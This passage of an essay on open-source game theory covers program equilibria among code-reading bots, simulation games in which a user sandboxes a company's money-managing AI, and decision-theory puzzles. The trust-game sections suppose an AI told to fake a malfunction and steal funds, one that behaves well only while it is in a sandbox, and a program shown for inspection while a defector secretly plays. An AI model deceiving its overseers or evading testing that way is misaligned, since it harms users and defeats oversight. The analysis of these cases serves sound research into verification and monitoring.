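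PrudentBot is harder to build than FairBot. To prove that FairBot defects against a defector, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's search finds no proof that the defector cooperates. An inconsistent system of arithmetic would prove everything, including that the defector cooperates, so PrudentBot has to assume for this step that arithmetic is consistent. Barasz and colleagues could simply let it use a stronger proof system.

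A program with a limited search can't avoid the problem this way. It must prove, within *k* characters, that another search through proofs of up to *k* characters found nothing, and that proof may need more than *k* characters. Duclaux and colleagues built a bounded PrudentBot and proved that it defects against unconditional cooperators. They couldn't determine whether it cooperates with copies of itself or with DupocBot. It cooperates with both if the necessary proofs fit within the limit; otherwise, all of these programs defect. The same unsolved problem left nine of the pairings open.

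No program does best against all opponents, because for any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program.

### Cooperating on the strength of a simulation

If each program starts by running the other to see what it does, neither ever reaches a decision, because the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on.

Oesterheld's remedy in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) is a program that cooperates immediately with some small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. Such a program is called "grounded" because the chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that acts without simulating its opponent.

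When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a probability ε of being the last. The program at the end of the chain cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start. So both players' programs are certain to cooperate, however long the chain is. The chain contains 1/ε programs on average, which is 10 if ε is 0.1 and 100 if ε is 0.01. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the whole program in a few lines of code but notes that it can take a long time to run.

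Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here the game is played only once, and the "previous round" is simulated.

The grounded program sometimes cooperates with a defector, so ε can't be too large. A program that always defects against it gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4ε. If ε is at most 1/2, this is no better than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

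A player can do better, though, by submitting a program that defects only some of the time. Suppose it cooperates with probability *p* when it faces the grounded program. It can't behave well only when someone is testing it, because it receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game. But it randomises afresh each time it runs, so it may cooperate in the simulation and then defect for real. The grounded program cooperates with probability *c* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*, and the other player expects

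3*pc* + 5(1 − *p*)*c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)*p* − (1 − ε)*p*².

If *p* = 1, this comes to 3. Its graph curves downwards, so 3 is the most the player can get provided that the slope at *p* = 1 isn't negative. That slope is (3 − 5ε) − 2(1 − ε) = 1 − 3ε, so full cooperation is a best response only if ε is at most 1/3.

Considering a player who defects very rarely, with probability δ, gives the same limit. Each real defection earns the player 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. The simulation shows a defection with probability (1 − ε)δ, and the grounded program then defects, so the player usually loses 3. Occasional defection therefore raises the player's average payoff if 2 is more than 3(1 − ε), that is, if ε is above 1/3. If ε is 0.4, for example, a program that always defects averages only 2.6, but one that cooperates five times out of six averages about 3.02.

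The limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4 rather than 5. With those payoffs, defecting gains a player 1 whatever the other player does, and randomising has no advantage over always defecting.

Oesterheld also asked what happens when players choose different methods. Setting aside limits on proof length, he showed that the grounded program and FairBot cooperate with each other. The grounded program cooperates if FairBot does, because it copies FairBot, and FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the grounded program cooperates. By Löb's theorem, these two facts imply that both cooperate. PrudentBot can join them after a small change. Because the grounded program occasionally cooperates with defectors, PrudentBot has to accept an opponent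 that defects against defectors with high probability rather than always. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the others. Two players who have never communicated can therefore cooperate even if they use different methods, which they couldn't do by comparing text.

### Several players and shared coin tosses

With three players, the grounded program may never finish. If it runs both of its opponents, each of those runs two more programs, and the number of simulations tends to grow too fast for ε to stop it. If ε is 0.1, the process finishes with probability at most 1/9.

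Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by setting a random limit on how deep each program's simulations can go. The program reads down a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 until it finds one below ε, and the count of numbers before that one is its "time step". At step 0 it acts at once. At a later step it runs all the programs at every earlier step and responds to the resulting history, much as a player in a repeated game would. It places the simulated programs at earlier steps by giving them the list with its first few entries removed, so the step falls with each level of simulation and the process has to end. The number of simulations still grows very quickly, but most of them are duplicates, and a program that stores its results needs only a finite time on average.

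If all the programs read the same list of random numbers, a full folk theorem holds. The players can sustain any payoffs they could reach by coordinating their randomisation, as long as each gets more than their minimax payoff. If each program has its own private list, the players cannot sustain some of these payoffs.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, and if two do, everyone gets 9 whatever the third pirate does. One lawyer can't stop a defector. The other two pirates could also defect, but the first would still get 14, because the game pays the first two defectors in order.

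Suppose the first pirate's program defects three-quarters of the time, and each of the other two pirates sees it defect either in all of their own simulations or in none. Each detects the defection with probability 3/4, but independently, so both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. The first pirate averages 10.75, which is better than 10. With a shared list, the other two would notice the defection together and could hire their lawyers together. Cooper and colleagues prove that without one, no set of programs that rely only on simulation can sustain full cooperation among these pirates. Copies of a CliqueBot-style program could, because comparing texts exposes a changed program even when a simulation would show it cooperating.

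Private randomness does not cause this harm when each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, each depending on one player's action. Average payoffs then don't depend on whether punishments coincide, and the folk theorem holds for all outcomes that the players can reach by randomising independently.

With only two players, running the other program more than once can help. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, the first player has $3 to keep or send. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and the second player either keeps it all or returns $4. Suppose the second player's program is greedy with a small probability δ. If the first player's program runs it once and sends the money only if the result is fair, the second player gains about 4δ from being greedy and loses about 2δ because the first player sometimes keeps the money, so occasional greed is profitable. If the first player's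 program runs it twice and requires both results to be fair, the second player expects (1 − δ)²(2 + 4δ), which is never more than the $2 from always being fair. This works only because the second player's program doesn't run simulations. If it did, the two programs might never finish.

### What each method asks of the other program

The three methods ask for very different things from the program they examine.

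| Method | What the other program has to provide | What can prevent cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing text | The exact text agreed in advance | A comment, an extra space, a different author |
| Finding a proof | Code simple enough for a short proof about its behaviour | Tangled code, or a large neural network |
| Running a simulation | A working copy that the other side can run on chosen inputs | Long running times, or misbehaviour that the sample misses |

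Even if a program would always cooperate, DupocBot defects against it when its code is too tangled for DupocBot to prove that it will cooperate. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it gives programmers a reason to write code whose cooperation is easy to verify. They suggest that two organisations could similarly inspect each other thoroughly, then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. Unlike a contract, the statement works without enforcement, because each organisation already has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will.

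Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation mainly because a large neural network is easy to run, while proving anything useful about what it will do may be impossible. An agent can simulate a program without understanding it, so even an opaque program can earn its cooperation. But simulation gives weaker assurance than proof. A proof that an opponent will cooperate rules out betrayal, whereas a simulation shows only what the program did on that run. If the program randomises, it may act differently in the actual interaction.

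All of these methods also work only if the program a player shows is the one that actually plays. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of the setup. A player who displayed a copy of CliqueBot, DupocBot or the grounded program but secretly ran a defector would get 5 against an opponent that runs the displayed program.

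## When does paying to simulate an agent make it worth trusting?

The programs in the previous section could read each other for free. Often, though, only one side can examine the other, and doing so takes time or money. A saver considering letting an AI system manage her money might be able to test it first, but she has to decide whether the test is worth the time or money, and the company that built the system can guess how she will decide.

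Kovařík and colleagues model this situation as a *simulation game*, which adds an option to a two-player base game. One player, the simulator, can pay a cost *c* to learn exactly which action the other player will take, and then play a best response to it. The other player doesn't find out whether they have been simulated. Unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, this simulator simulates the other player only when doing so seems worthwhile.

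### Alice and Bobble

Their main example is a *trust game*. Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to defect, by pretending to malfunction while it siphons off the whole $150,000. Alice can trust the AI with her money or walk out. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

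| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the AI defects with probability *d*, trusting it earns Alice 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* = 25 − 125*d* on average, so she gains by trusting it only if *d* is below 20%. But if Alice trusts the AI, Bobble earns 150 by having it defect and only 25 by having it cooperate. Alice foresees this and walks out, so neither earns anything.

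Bobble then shares part of the AI's source code. For $7,000 Alice can now hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and see what it will do. She hires the AI if it cooperates and walks out if it defects, which adds a row to the table:

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice simulates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

In any equilibrium where Alice simulates, both sides have to randomise. If the AI always cooperated, Alice could save $7,000 by trusting it blindly, but then Bobble would do better by having it defect. If Alice were sure the AI would defect, she wouldn't pay for a simulation. Players randomise between two options only if both have the same expected payoff, which is enough to work out the probabilities.

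Cooperating earns Bobble 25 whether Alice simulates or trusts blindly. Defecting earns 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. If she trusts blindly with probability *t*, cooperating and defecting earn Bobble the same on average when 150*t* = 25, so *t* = 1/6. Alice therefore simulates with probability 5/6.

Alice earns an average of 25 − 125*d* if she trusts blindly and 25(1 − *d*) − 7 if she simulates. These are equal when 100*d* = 7, so the AI defects 7% of the time. Alice then averages 16.25 with either option, which is better than walking out. Compared with the game without simulation, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

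Alice catches the AI defecting about 5.8% of the time, and it robs her about 1.2% of the time. Together they earn 41.25, compared with 50 under complete trust. Of the 8.75 difference, Alice spends about 5.8 on simulations, and the other 2.9 is profit lost when she catches the AI and walks away.

### Why some cheating remains

The AI still defects sometimes because Alice can't commit to checking it. If she could commit to simulating it slightly more than five times out of six, Bobble would do best by always having the AI cooperate, and Alice would average about 19.2 instead of 16.25. But every check would then show the AI cooperating, so without a binding commitment she would start to skip them.

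*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a principal who can make such a commitment. The principal wants to deploy an AI whose aims may conflict with their own, but can neither restrict its options nor punish it. They can, however, test the AI on the task without letting it know whether a given run is a test or real. By committing to a testing scheme in advance, the principal can both screen out a misaligned AI and discipline how it behaves.

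Economists have long studied a similar problem in law enforcement. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models citizens who gain *g* from a crime and lose *p* if an inspector catches them, and inspectors who pay *k* per inspection and earn *r* per crime found. In equilibrium, the crime rate is *k*/*r* and the inspection rate is *g*/*p*. A harsher penalty reduces inspections and leaves the crime rate unchanged, because each side's rate must leave the other side indifferent between its options.

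The same thing would happen to Alice and Bobble. If Bobble had to pay a fine of $50,000 whenever Alice caught its AI, defecting and cooperating would be equally good when 150*t* − 50(1 − *t*) = 25, or *t* = 3/8. Alice would simulate only 5/8 of the time, and the AI would still defect 7% of the time.

These figures depend on both sides working out the equilibrium and sticking to it. Ishikawa and Fontanari also modelled people who simply copy more successful peers. In very large populations, the rates of crime and inspection circled the equilibrium without settling there. In finite populations, chance eventually eliminated one of the strategies, and high penalties made it more likely that crime would die out. Companies that learn by trial and error might likewise respond to fines, even though they wouldn't according to the equilibrium calculation.

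Simulation has made the AI worth trusting in one sense, because blind trust now earns Alice $16,250 on average, when before it would have cost her $100,000. But the AI isn't trustworthy in Parfit's sense, as it cooperates only because Alice may be simulating it. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) treats trust as a willingness to monitor less, and by that measure Alice trusts the AI one time in six. The paper finds that in repeated dealings, strategies that don't always monitor the other party can evolve and promote cooperation, most strongly when the temptation to defect is large. Alice and Bobble deal only once, so she can't monitor the AI less as it builds up a record.

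### What is a simulation worth?

Alice's decision depends on how much she would gain from knowing what the AI will do. Kovařík and colleagues define the *value of information* of simulation as the difference between two averages. One is what the simulator would earn by learning each action before responding to it, ignoring the cost. The other is the most the simulator could earn by choosing without that knowledge. If the simulated player takes action *b* with probability *P*(*b*), and *u*(*a*, *b*) is the simulator's payoff from answering *b* with *a*, then

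value of information = Σ *P*(*b*) · max*ₐ* *u*(*a*, *b*) − max*ₐ* Σ *P*(*b*) · *u*(*a*, *b*).

The maximum is inside the first sum because an informed simulator can choose a different answer to each action, while in the second term she has to choose one answer for all of them.

In the trust game, an informed Alice earns 25 whenever the AI cooperates and nothing when it defects, for an average of 25(1 − *d*). An uninformed Alice earns 25 − 125*d* on average by trusting and 0 by walking out, so she chooses whichever is higher.

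| AI defects | Best choice without simulating | Earns, uninformed | Earns, informed | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Trust | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 7% | Trust | 16.25 | 23.25 | 7 |
| 20% | Either | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 72% | Walk out | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 100% | Walk out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A simulation is worth nothing to Alice if she already knows whether the AI will cooperate or defect. Its value peaks at $20,000, when she would otherwise have no idea whether to trust the AI or walk out, so she would never pay more than that.

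Alice's expected payoff from simulating is her best uninformed payoff, plus the value of information, minus *c*. She therefore always simulates if the value of information is more than *c* and never does if it is less. She is willing to randomize only if the two are equal, so in any equilibrium where the simulator randomizes, the value of information is exactly *c*. Here, that means the AI defects just often enough for a simulation to be worth the $7,000 it costs.

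The value of information is also 7 when the AI defects 72% of the time, and Alice would then be willing to mix between simulating and walking out. But this can't be an equilibrium, because she would never trust the AI blindly. Bobble could gain only by having the AI cooperate, so the AI would stop defecting.

In other equilibria, however, Alice walks out without simulating, and the AI defects at least 72% of the time. She doesn't think a simulation is worth the money, and because she won't run one, Bobble has no reason to make the AI cooperate. Kovařík and colleagues prove that every pure-strategy equilibrium remains an equilibrium when simulation is introduced, as long as simulating isn't subsidised. So the option to simulate makes a good outcome possible, but the players could still end up in the old equilibrium.

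### Why cheaper simulation need not mean more of it

Alice doesn't simulate more often when the cost of simulating falls. Her probability of simulating came from the equation 150*t* = 25, which contains only Bobble's payoffs, so it is 5/6 at every cost between $0 and $20,000. The cost does change how often the AI defects, which is *c*/100, where *c* is the cost in thousands of dollars.

| Cost of simulating | Alice simulates | AI defects | Alice earns | Bobble earns |
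|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 1% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 5/6 | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 5/6 | 15% | 6.25 | 25 |
| Above 20 | Never | At least 20% | 0 | 0 |

If the price of simulating falls while the AI keeps defecting at the old rate, Alice wants to simulate every time. Bobble responds by having the AI defect less, until simulating is again worth exactly what it costs. A $1,000 price cut raises Alice's earnings by $1,250, which is more than she saves on simulations, because the AI also robs her less often.

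Bobble earns the same $25,000 whenever simulation costs between $0 and $20,000. It therefore has a strong reason to bring the cost below $20,000 by sharing some code, but no reason to reduce it further, even though Alice would benefit. Cheaper simulation also makes it easier to escape the bad equilibria. When simulating costs $7,000, Alice will pay for it only if she thinks there is at least a 28% chance that the AI will cooperate, but at $1,000 a 4% chance is enough.

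Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Any base game has a finite list of *breakpoints*, which are simulation costs at which the equilibria can change abruptly. Between two breakpoints, the simulator's strategy can stay the same while the simulated player's probabilities change linearly with the cost. In the trust game, the breakpoints are 0 and 20.

When the cost of simulation is below 0, someone is paying Alice to simulate, so she always does, and the AI always cooperates. Bobble is now a leader in the sense used earlier, since Alice is certain to see the AI's action and respond to it. A follow-up paper, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), gives a reason to doubt that Bobble could achieve this in practice. Even if Bobble paid Alice to simulate, she would be tempted to do a less thorough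 job and keep some of the money.

Solan and Yariv (2004) found something similar for spying in *Games with espionage*, where one player can buy imperfect information about the other's plans. In nearly all games where each player has two options, the cost determines whether the spy buys information but not how much. The spy also acts as if the information were certain, even though it is sometimes wrong.

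The result depends on how the information is priced. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (Young and Belmonte, 2020) considers a buyer who pays an "oracle" for a chance of learning the other player's exact action, and can pay more for a better chance. In one of the games, the other player effectively hides either $1 or $2, and the buyer wins the money by guessing which. As information gets cheaper, the buyer at first buys a better chance of an answer, while the hider's strategy stays the same. Once that chance reaches 1/2, the buyer stops increasing it, and the hider starts to choose the safer $1 more often.

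In this example, the early stage exists because each extra percentage point costs more than the last. If every point cost the same, the buyer would buy a chance of either 0 or exactly 1/2. Alice faces this constant cost, because simulating twice as often costs her twice as much.

### When trust is the only thing missing

The trust game belongs to a much larger class of games in which simulation helps both players. Kovařík and colleagues define a *pure-commitment equilibrium* as the result when the simulated player can commit to a single action in full view of the simulator, who then plays a best response. A *generalised trust game* is one where every pure-commitment equilibrium is strictly better for both players than every Nash equilibrium of the base game. In such a game, the only obstacle to a better outcome is that the simulator can't rely on what the simulated player will do.

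Their theorem says that if simulation is cheap enough, every generalised trust game has an equilibrium in which the simulator sometimes simulates and both players do strictly better than in any equilibrium of the base game. (There is a technical condition: if the simulator has several best responses to an action, the simulated player must not care which one she picks.)

The proof builds the equilibrium out of three actions. Let *b* be the action that the simulated player would most like to commit to, and *a* the simulator's best response to it. In the trust game these are cooperating and trusting. The pair can't be an equilibrium of the base game, because by definition it is better than all of them. The simulator is already playing a best response, so the simulated player must be the one who gains by deviating, to some action *d*. Deviating to *d* helps the simulated player if the simulator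 plays *a* without simulating, but not if she simulates, because *b* is the simulated player's best action when she can see it and respond.

The simulator can therefore simulate just often enough to make *b* and *d* equally attractive. The probability she needs is

(gain from *d* if unseen) / (gain from *d* if unseen + loss from *d* if seen),

which for Bobble is 125/(125 + 25), or 5/6. If there are several tempting deviations, the one that matters has the highest ratio of gain to loss. The simulated player in turn chooses *d* just often enough to make the value of information equal to *c*, and that probability shrinks in proportion to *c*. As simulation gets cheaper, play gets closer and closer to the pair *a* and *b*. Since that pair is strictly better for both players than any equilibrium of the base game, so is the new equilibrium once *c* is small enough. (If the simulated player has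 several equally good commitments that call for different responses, the proof is simpler, and the simulator always simulates.)

Hume's farmers are also playing a generalised trust game, because both do better if the farmer who receives help first can visibly commit to returning it. Suppose the neighbour can find out that farmer's real policy, but doing so lowers the neighbour's payoff by 0.1. By the same reasoning as before, the neighbour checks half the time and otherwise helps without checking, and 10% of the time the farmer plans not to return the help. The neighbour's expected payoff is then 2.7 and the farmer's is 3. This works for any reduction below 2/3.

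The Prisoner's Dilemma is not a generalised trust game, because neither suspect gains by committing to a fixed action. The value of information from simulating the other suspect is also always zero, since confessing is the best response whatever the simulation shows. Simulation addresses mistrust of the simulated player, but here the simulator is just as likely to defect.

Solan and Yariv reached a related conclusion about "chain-store" games, where a firm considers entering a market and an established shop decides whether to fight it. Spying takes place only if the payoffs would differ from the ordinary equilibrium when the shop commits first and visibly. Otherwise, nobody has a reason to pay to see what the other side has decided.

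### Why there is no quick test for other games

Outside this class, simulation may help one player at the other's expense or even harm both, as the next two sections describe. There is probably no quick way to predict its effect in every game. Kovařík and colleagues proved that it is *co-NP-hard* to decide whether the option to simulate creates a new equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as every old one. Computer scientists know of no method that answers such questions quickly in every large case, and most believe that none exists.

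The proof starts from another hard question, whether a complicated game has an equilibrium that gives the first player more than some amount *x*. It places this game inside a larger one, in which the players first vote on whether to play it. Without simulation, both vote to play. With simulation, the first player can see the second player's vote, and the payoffs make it best for the second player to vote against playing, after which the first player does the same. The first player then gets exactly *x*, and the second gets more than the complicated game could give. Simulation therefore leaves both players at least as well off only if the complicated game has no equilibrium that gives the first player more than *x*. Anyone who could quickly tell whether simulation helps could also quickly answer the original question.

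This is a worst-case result. Most games have no exact coincidences among their payoffs, and cheap simulation makes these games easier to analyze. Each player mixes between at most two options, so a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. But to decide whether simulation is an improvement, we also need to know what would happen without it, which can be harder to work out.

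### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that simulation is perfectly accurate, but small errors have little effect in the trust game. If a simulation wrongly clears a defecting AI 10% of the time, Alice has to simulate about 93% of the time instead of 83%, and the AI defects 7.8% of the time instead of 7%. But if the error rate is above 1/6, a defecting AI earns Bobble more than 150 × 1/6 = 25 on average even if Alice simulates every time, so simulation no longer deters Bobble and Alice walks out.

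This calculation is the same whether the errors come from a careless programmer or from an AI that sometimes notices it is in a sandbox and behaves well until it gets out. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the AI can't tell when it is in a sandbox, and warn that this may become harder to ensure as AI agents grow more capable. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) includes a simulation problem among its benchmarks for algorithms that make decisions without a record of which situations they have already faced.

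Perfect accuracy here also means that Alice learns the AI's exact action, including the outcome of any random choice it makes. If she could learn only the probabilities, Bobble could exploit the difference, as a later section discusses.

In this model, only Alice can simulate the other agent. If Bobble could also simulate Alice, each agent's action might depend on what it expected the other's simulation to show, which could lead to the endless chain of simulations described in the previous section.

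Finally, the simulator always plays a best response to what she sees. She can't threaten to turn down an acceptable offer to get a better one, because once she has seen the offer, refusing it would only hurt her. A simulator with a reputation to protect might refuse anyway, and Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out such behaviour limits where their results apply.

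## When does being predictable let others exploit an agent?

Bobble gained by letting Alice look inside its AI because both wanted the deal to go ahead. A player in a zero-sum game has no such reason to let its opponent look inside its AI, because the opponent can win only what the player loses.

### Guessing a number

Kovařík and colleagues illustrate pure conflict with a guessing game. One player, the hider, picks a whole number from 1 to *N*, and the other tries to guess it. The hider pays the guesser 1 for a correct guess, and the guesser pays the hider 1 for a wrong one.

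Without simulation, the hider should pick every number with equal probability, because the guesser would exploit any number the hider favoured. A guess is then right with probability 1/*N*. The guesser averages 1/*N* − (*N* − 1)/*N* = 2/*N* − 1, and the hider averages 1 − 2/*N*. If the guesser can simulate the hider for free, every guess is right, and the hider loses 1 each time.

| Numbers to choose from | Hider's average without simulation | Hider's average with free simulation |
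|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 10 | 0.8 | −1 |
| 100 | 0.98 | −1 |

Choosing at random no longer protects the hider, because simulation in this model reveals the exact number, however the hider arrived at it.

Charging for simulation doesn't help the hider much either. With ten numbers, seeing the hider's number raises the guesser's average from −0.8 to 1, so the guesser simulates every time if the price is below 1.8. Alice simulated only five times out of six, because the AI mostly cooperated and she could skip some checks. The hider could make simulation less worthwhile only by favouring some number, and the guesser could then win more often by guessing that number. At a price of 0.5, the guesser wins 1 from the hider each round and spends half of it on simulation, so the guesser averages 0.5 and the hider −1.

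Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any zero-sum game, however large the fee for simulating, the option to simulate never helps the simulated player and never hurts the simulator. The simulator can always ignore the option and play as before. When she doesn't simulate, she plays a best response to the other player's strategy, which gives that player no more than the ordinary game would. When she does simulate, she can choose the response to each action that hurts the other player most, so that player does no better. The other player doesn't receive her fee for simulating, so the fee doesn't raise that player's payoff.

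Being simulated does not always hurt a player, though. An opponent who has read the whole strategy of a perfect noughts and crosses player still can't do better than draw. The same is true in any zero-sum game where a player has a best strategy that involves no randomising. But in rock-paper-scissors, players are safe only if they are unpredictable, and most people are bad at that. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) mentions an online bot that predicts its human opponents' moves. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

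### A partnership that never starts

In zero-sum games, the simulator gains what the other player loses, but Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which simulation leaves both players worse off. A founder invites a partner to join a startup. If the partner accepts, the business succeeds, and the partner puts their share of the profit in an account with a four-letter password. The founder can then leave the account alone or try to guess the password and steal the money.

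| Outcome | Founder gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Partner declines | 0 | 0 |
| Founder leaves the account alone | 100 | 100 |
| Founder guesses the password | 200 | −10 |
| Founder guesses wrong and goes to jail | −999 | 123 |

The −10 reflects the opportunities the partner gave up to join. The partner gets more than 100 when the founder goes to jail, and Kovařík and colleagues cite research on schadenfreude to support this payoff.

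We can work out what happens by starting from the end:

1. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords. If the partner picks one at random, a guess is almost certain to fail. The founder would have to be about 92% sure of the password before guessing was better than leaving the account alone.
2. The partner can see this, so the partner accepts, and both get 100.
3. Now suppose the founder can simulate the partner choosing the password. Once the money is in the account, stealing it gains the founder 100, so the founder will simulate if doing so costs less than 100.
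4. The partner can see this too. Accepting would now lead to −10 and declining to 0, so the partner declines, and both get 0.

The founder loses 100 by being able to simulate the partner, even though nobody has to use that ability. If the founder could visibly give it up, the partnership would go ahead. Here the player who might cheat is the one running the simulation, whereas in the trust game that player was the one being simulated. The partner's own trustworthiness makes no difference. Simulation reveals the partner's password along with their intentions, and whether an agent can reveal its intentions without its secrets is the subject of a later section.

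Which of these cases applies can depend on the cost of simulation. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, Alice can trust Bob or walk out. If she trusts him, Bob chooses between a guessing game in which Alice almost certainly loses 150 and a joint project that earns them 100 each. Without simulation, Bob would choose the guessing game, so Alice walks out. If Alice can simulate Bob for free, she would win the guessing game and steal his profit from the project, so Bob walks out.

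If simulation costs 101, however, Alice will pay for it to protect herself but not just to steal. Seeing Bob's choice is worth 300 to her if he picks the guessing game, because she wins 150 instead of losing it, and only 100 if he picks the project. In equilibrium, Alice simulates a quarter of the time and Bob picks the guessing game less than 1% of the time. Alice averages nearly 100. Bob averages 75, because Alice still steals from him when she has already paid to simulate him.

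### A buyer who pays to lose

The partner avoids a loss by declining. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a buyer who could also decline at no cost, but who loses money on average if he follows causal decision theory. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both know her predictions are right 75% of the time.

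Whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that she predicted his choice and left that box empty. The box is worth an expected 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so he loses an average of 25 cents by paying $1 for it.

A causal decision theorist reasons that nothing he does now can change what is in the boxes, so he estimates how likely each one is to contain money without treating his own choice as evidence. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be the probabilities that the seller expected him to buy the first box, the second box or neither. The first box contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, so he buys it, expecting to gain at least 50 cents. Once he has paid, he takes his own choice into account, agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty, and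 regrets buying it.

The seller can make money even if her predictions are only slightly better than chance. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in a box instead of $3. The buyer will think that at least one box is worth $1.01 or more, but whichever he buys is worth about 99 cents.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. That day, the buyer forecasts his Tuesday choice as he would any other event, and he expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average. He therefore pays the 20 cents, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

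Causal decision theorists accept that their advice on Newcomb's problem changes once the predictor has made its prediction, because only a commitment made beforehand could affect the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that no prediction is made between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller has already made hers by Monday.

### Tossing a coin, or keeping the dollar

The buyer could toss a coin to choose between the boxes. If the seller can't predict the coin, the buyer has at least an even chance of getting the $3 and gains at least 50 cents on average. But a causal decision theorist has no reason to prefer the coin. He would consider it only if both boxes seemed equally good, and even then he could just as well break the tie alphabetically.

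The seller can also discourage coin tossing. If she leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss, a buyer who expects this may keep his dollar. She does better if she can see the toss and then empty the boxes. Tossing the coin would then cause the buyer to lose his dollar, so he goes back to buying whichever box looks better.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends causal decision theory and doubts that anyone could make some of these predictions. In a related puzzle, people choose one box or two and then bet on whether the predictor foresaw their choice. People who reason causally may never settle on an answer, because leaning towards one choice makes them think the predictor foresaw it, and then the other looks better. Neal imagines such a person pressing a button to switch between the choices until a clock stops at an unknown moment, which makes the final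 choice effectively random. Predicting it with even 80% accuracy would require simulating the person's thoughts in detail, including distractions such as an uncomfortable chair.

The buyer's reasoning could also go in circles, which might protect a human buyer who keeps wavering. It wouldn't protect a deterministic program, because a seller with its source code can run it and see which box it buys. Oesterheld and Conitzer are not satisfied by the reply that such a program isn't really following causal decision theory. The rock-paper-scissors bot's record also suggests that many people are predictable even when they have good reason not to be.

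Some philosophers require a choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best to someone who knows they will make it. None of the buyer's three options is ratifiable. If he knows he will buy one box, the other looks better, and if he knows he will buy neither, both probably contain $3. Only tossing a fair coin is ratifiable, and the seller can rule that out too by leaving the boxes empty when she predicts a coin toss.

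The simplest answer is to refuse to buy, as an evidential decision theorist does because she treats choosing a box as evidence that it is empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a cautious version of causal decision theory in which the buyer considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set that is worst for it. For each box, at least one set implies that it is probably empty, so he buys neither, although he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

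Oesterheld and Conitzer call their example "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory. It is certainly a strong one against using that theory in a program whose code others can read. But someone who always refuses is as easy to predict as someone who always buys. A seller who foresees the refusal puts $3 in each box, and the refuser leaves the $6 behind but loses nothing. The buyer loses money because he ignores the evidence his choice gives about the prediction.

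### Threats aimed at people who will yield

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a puzzle called *counterfactual blackmail*. An AI system has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code and can predict its responses perfectly. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market, costing the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus does nothing for a day, and the AI can stop it only by paying the researcher $100 million. Like the blackmailer discussed earlier, the researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if the AI is almost certain to pay.

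If the virus is already out, paying costs the AI $100 million and refusing costs it $150 million or more, so an AI that follows causal decision theory pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the researcher foresees that the AI would refuse, the researcher doesn't release the virus, and the AI loses nothing. The threat is credible because the virus will go off without any further decision by the researcher.

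Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the AI should follow the best overall policy, as an updateless agent does, and refuse even after seeing the virus. The researcher predicts what the AI would do on seeing the virus, so that response determines whether there will be a virus. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that setting aside such an observation may seem strange.

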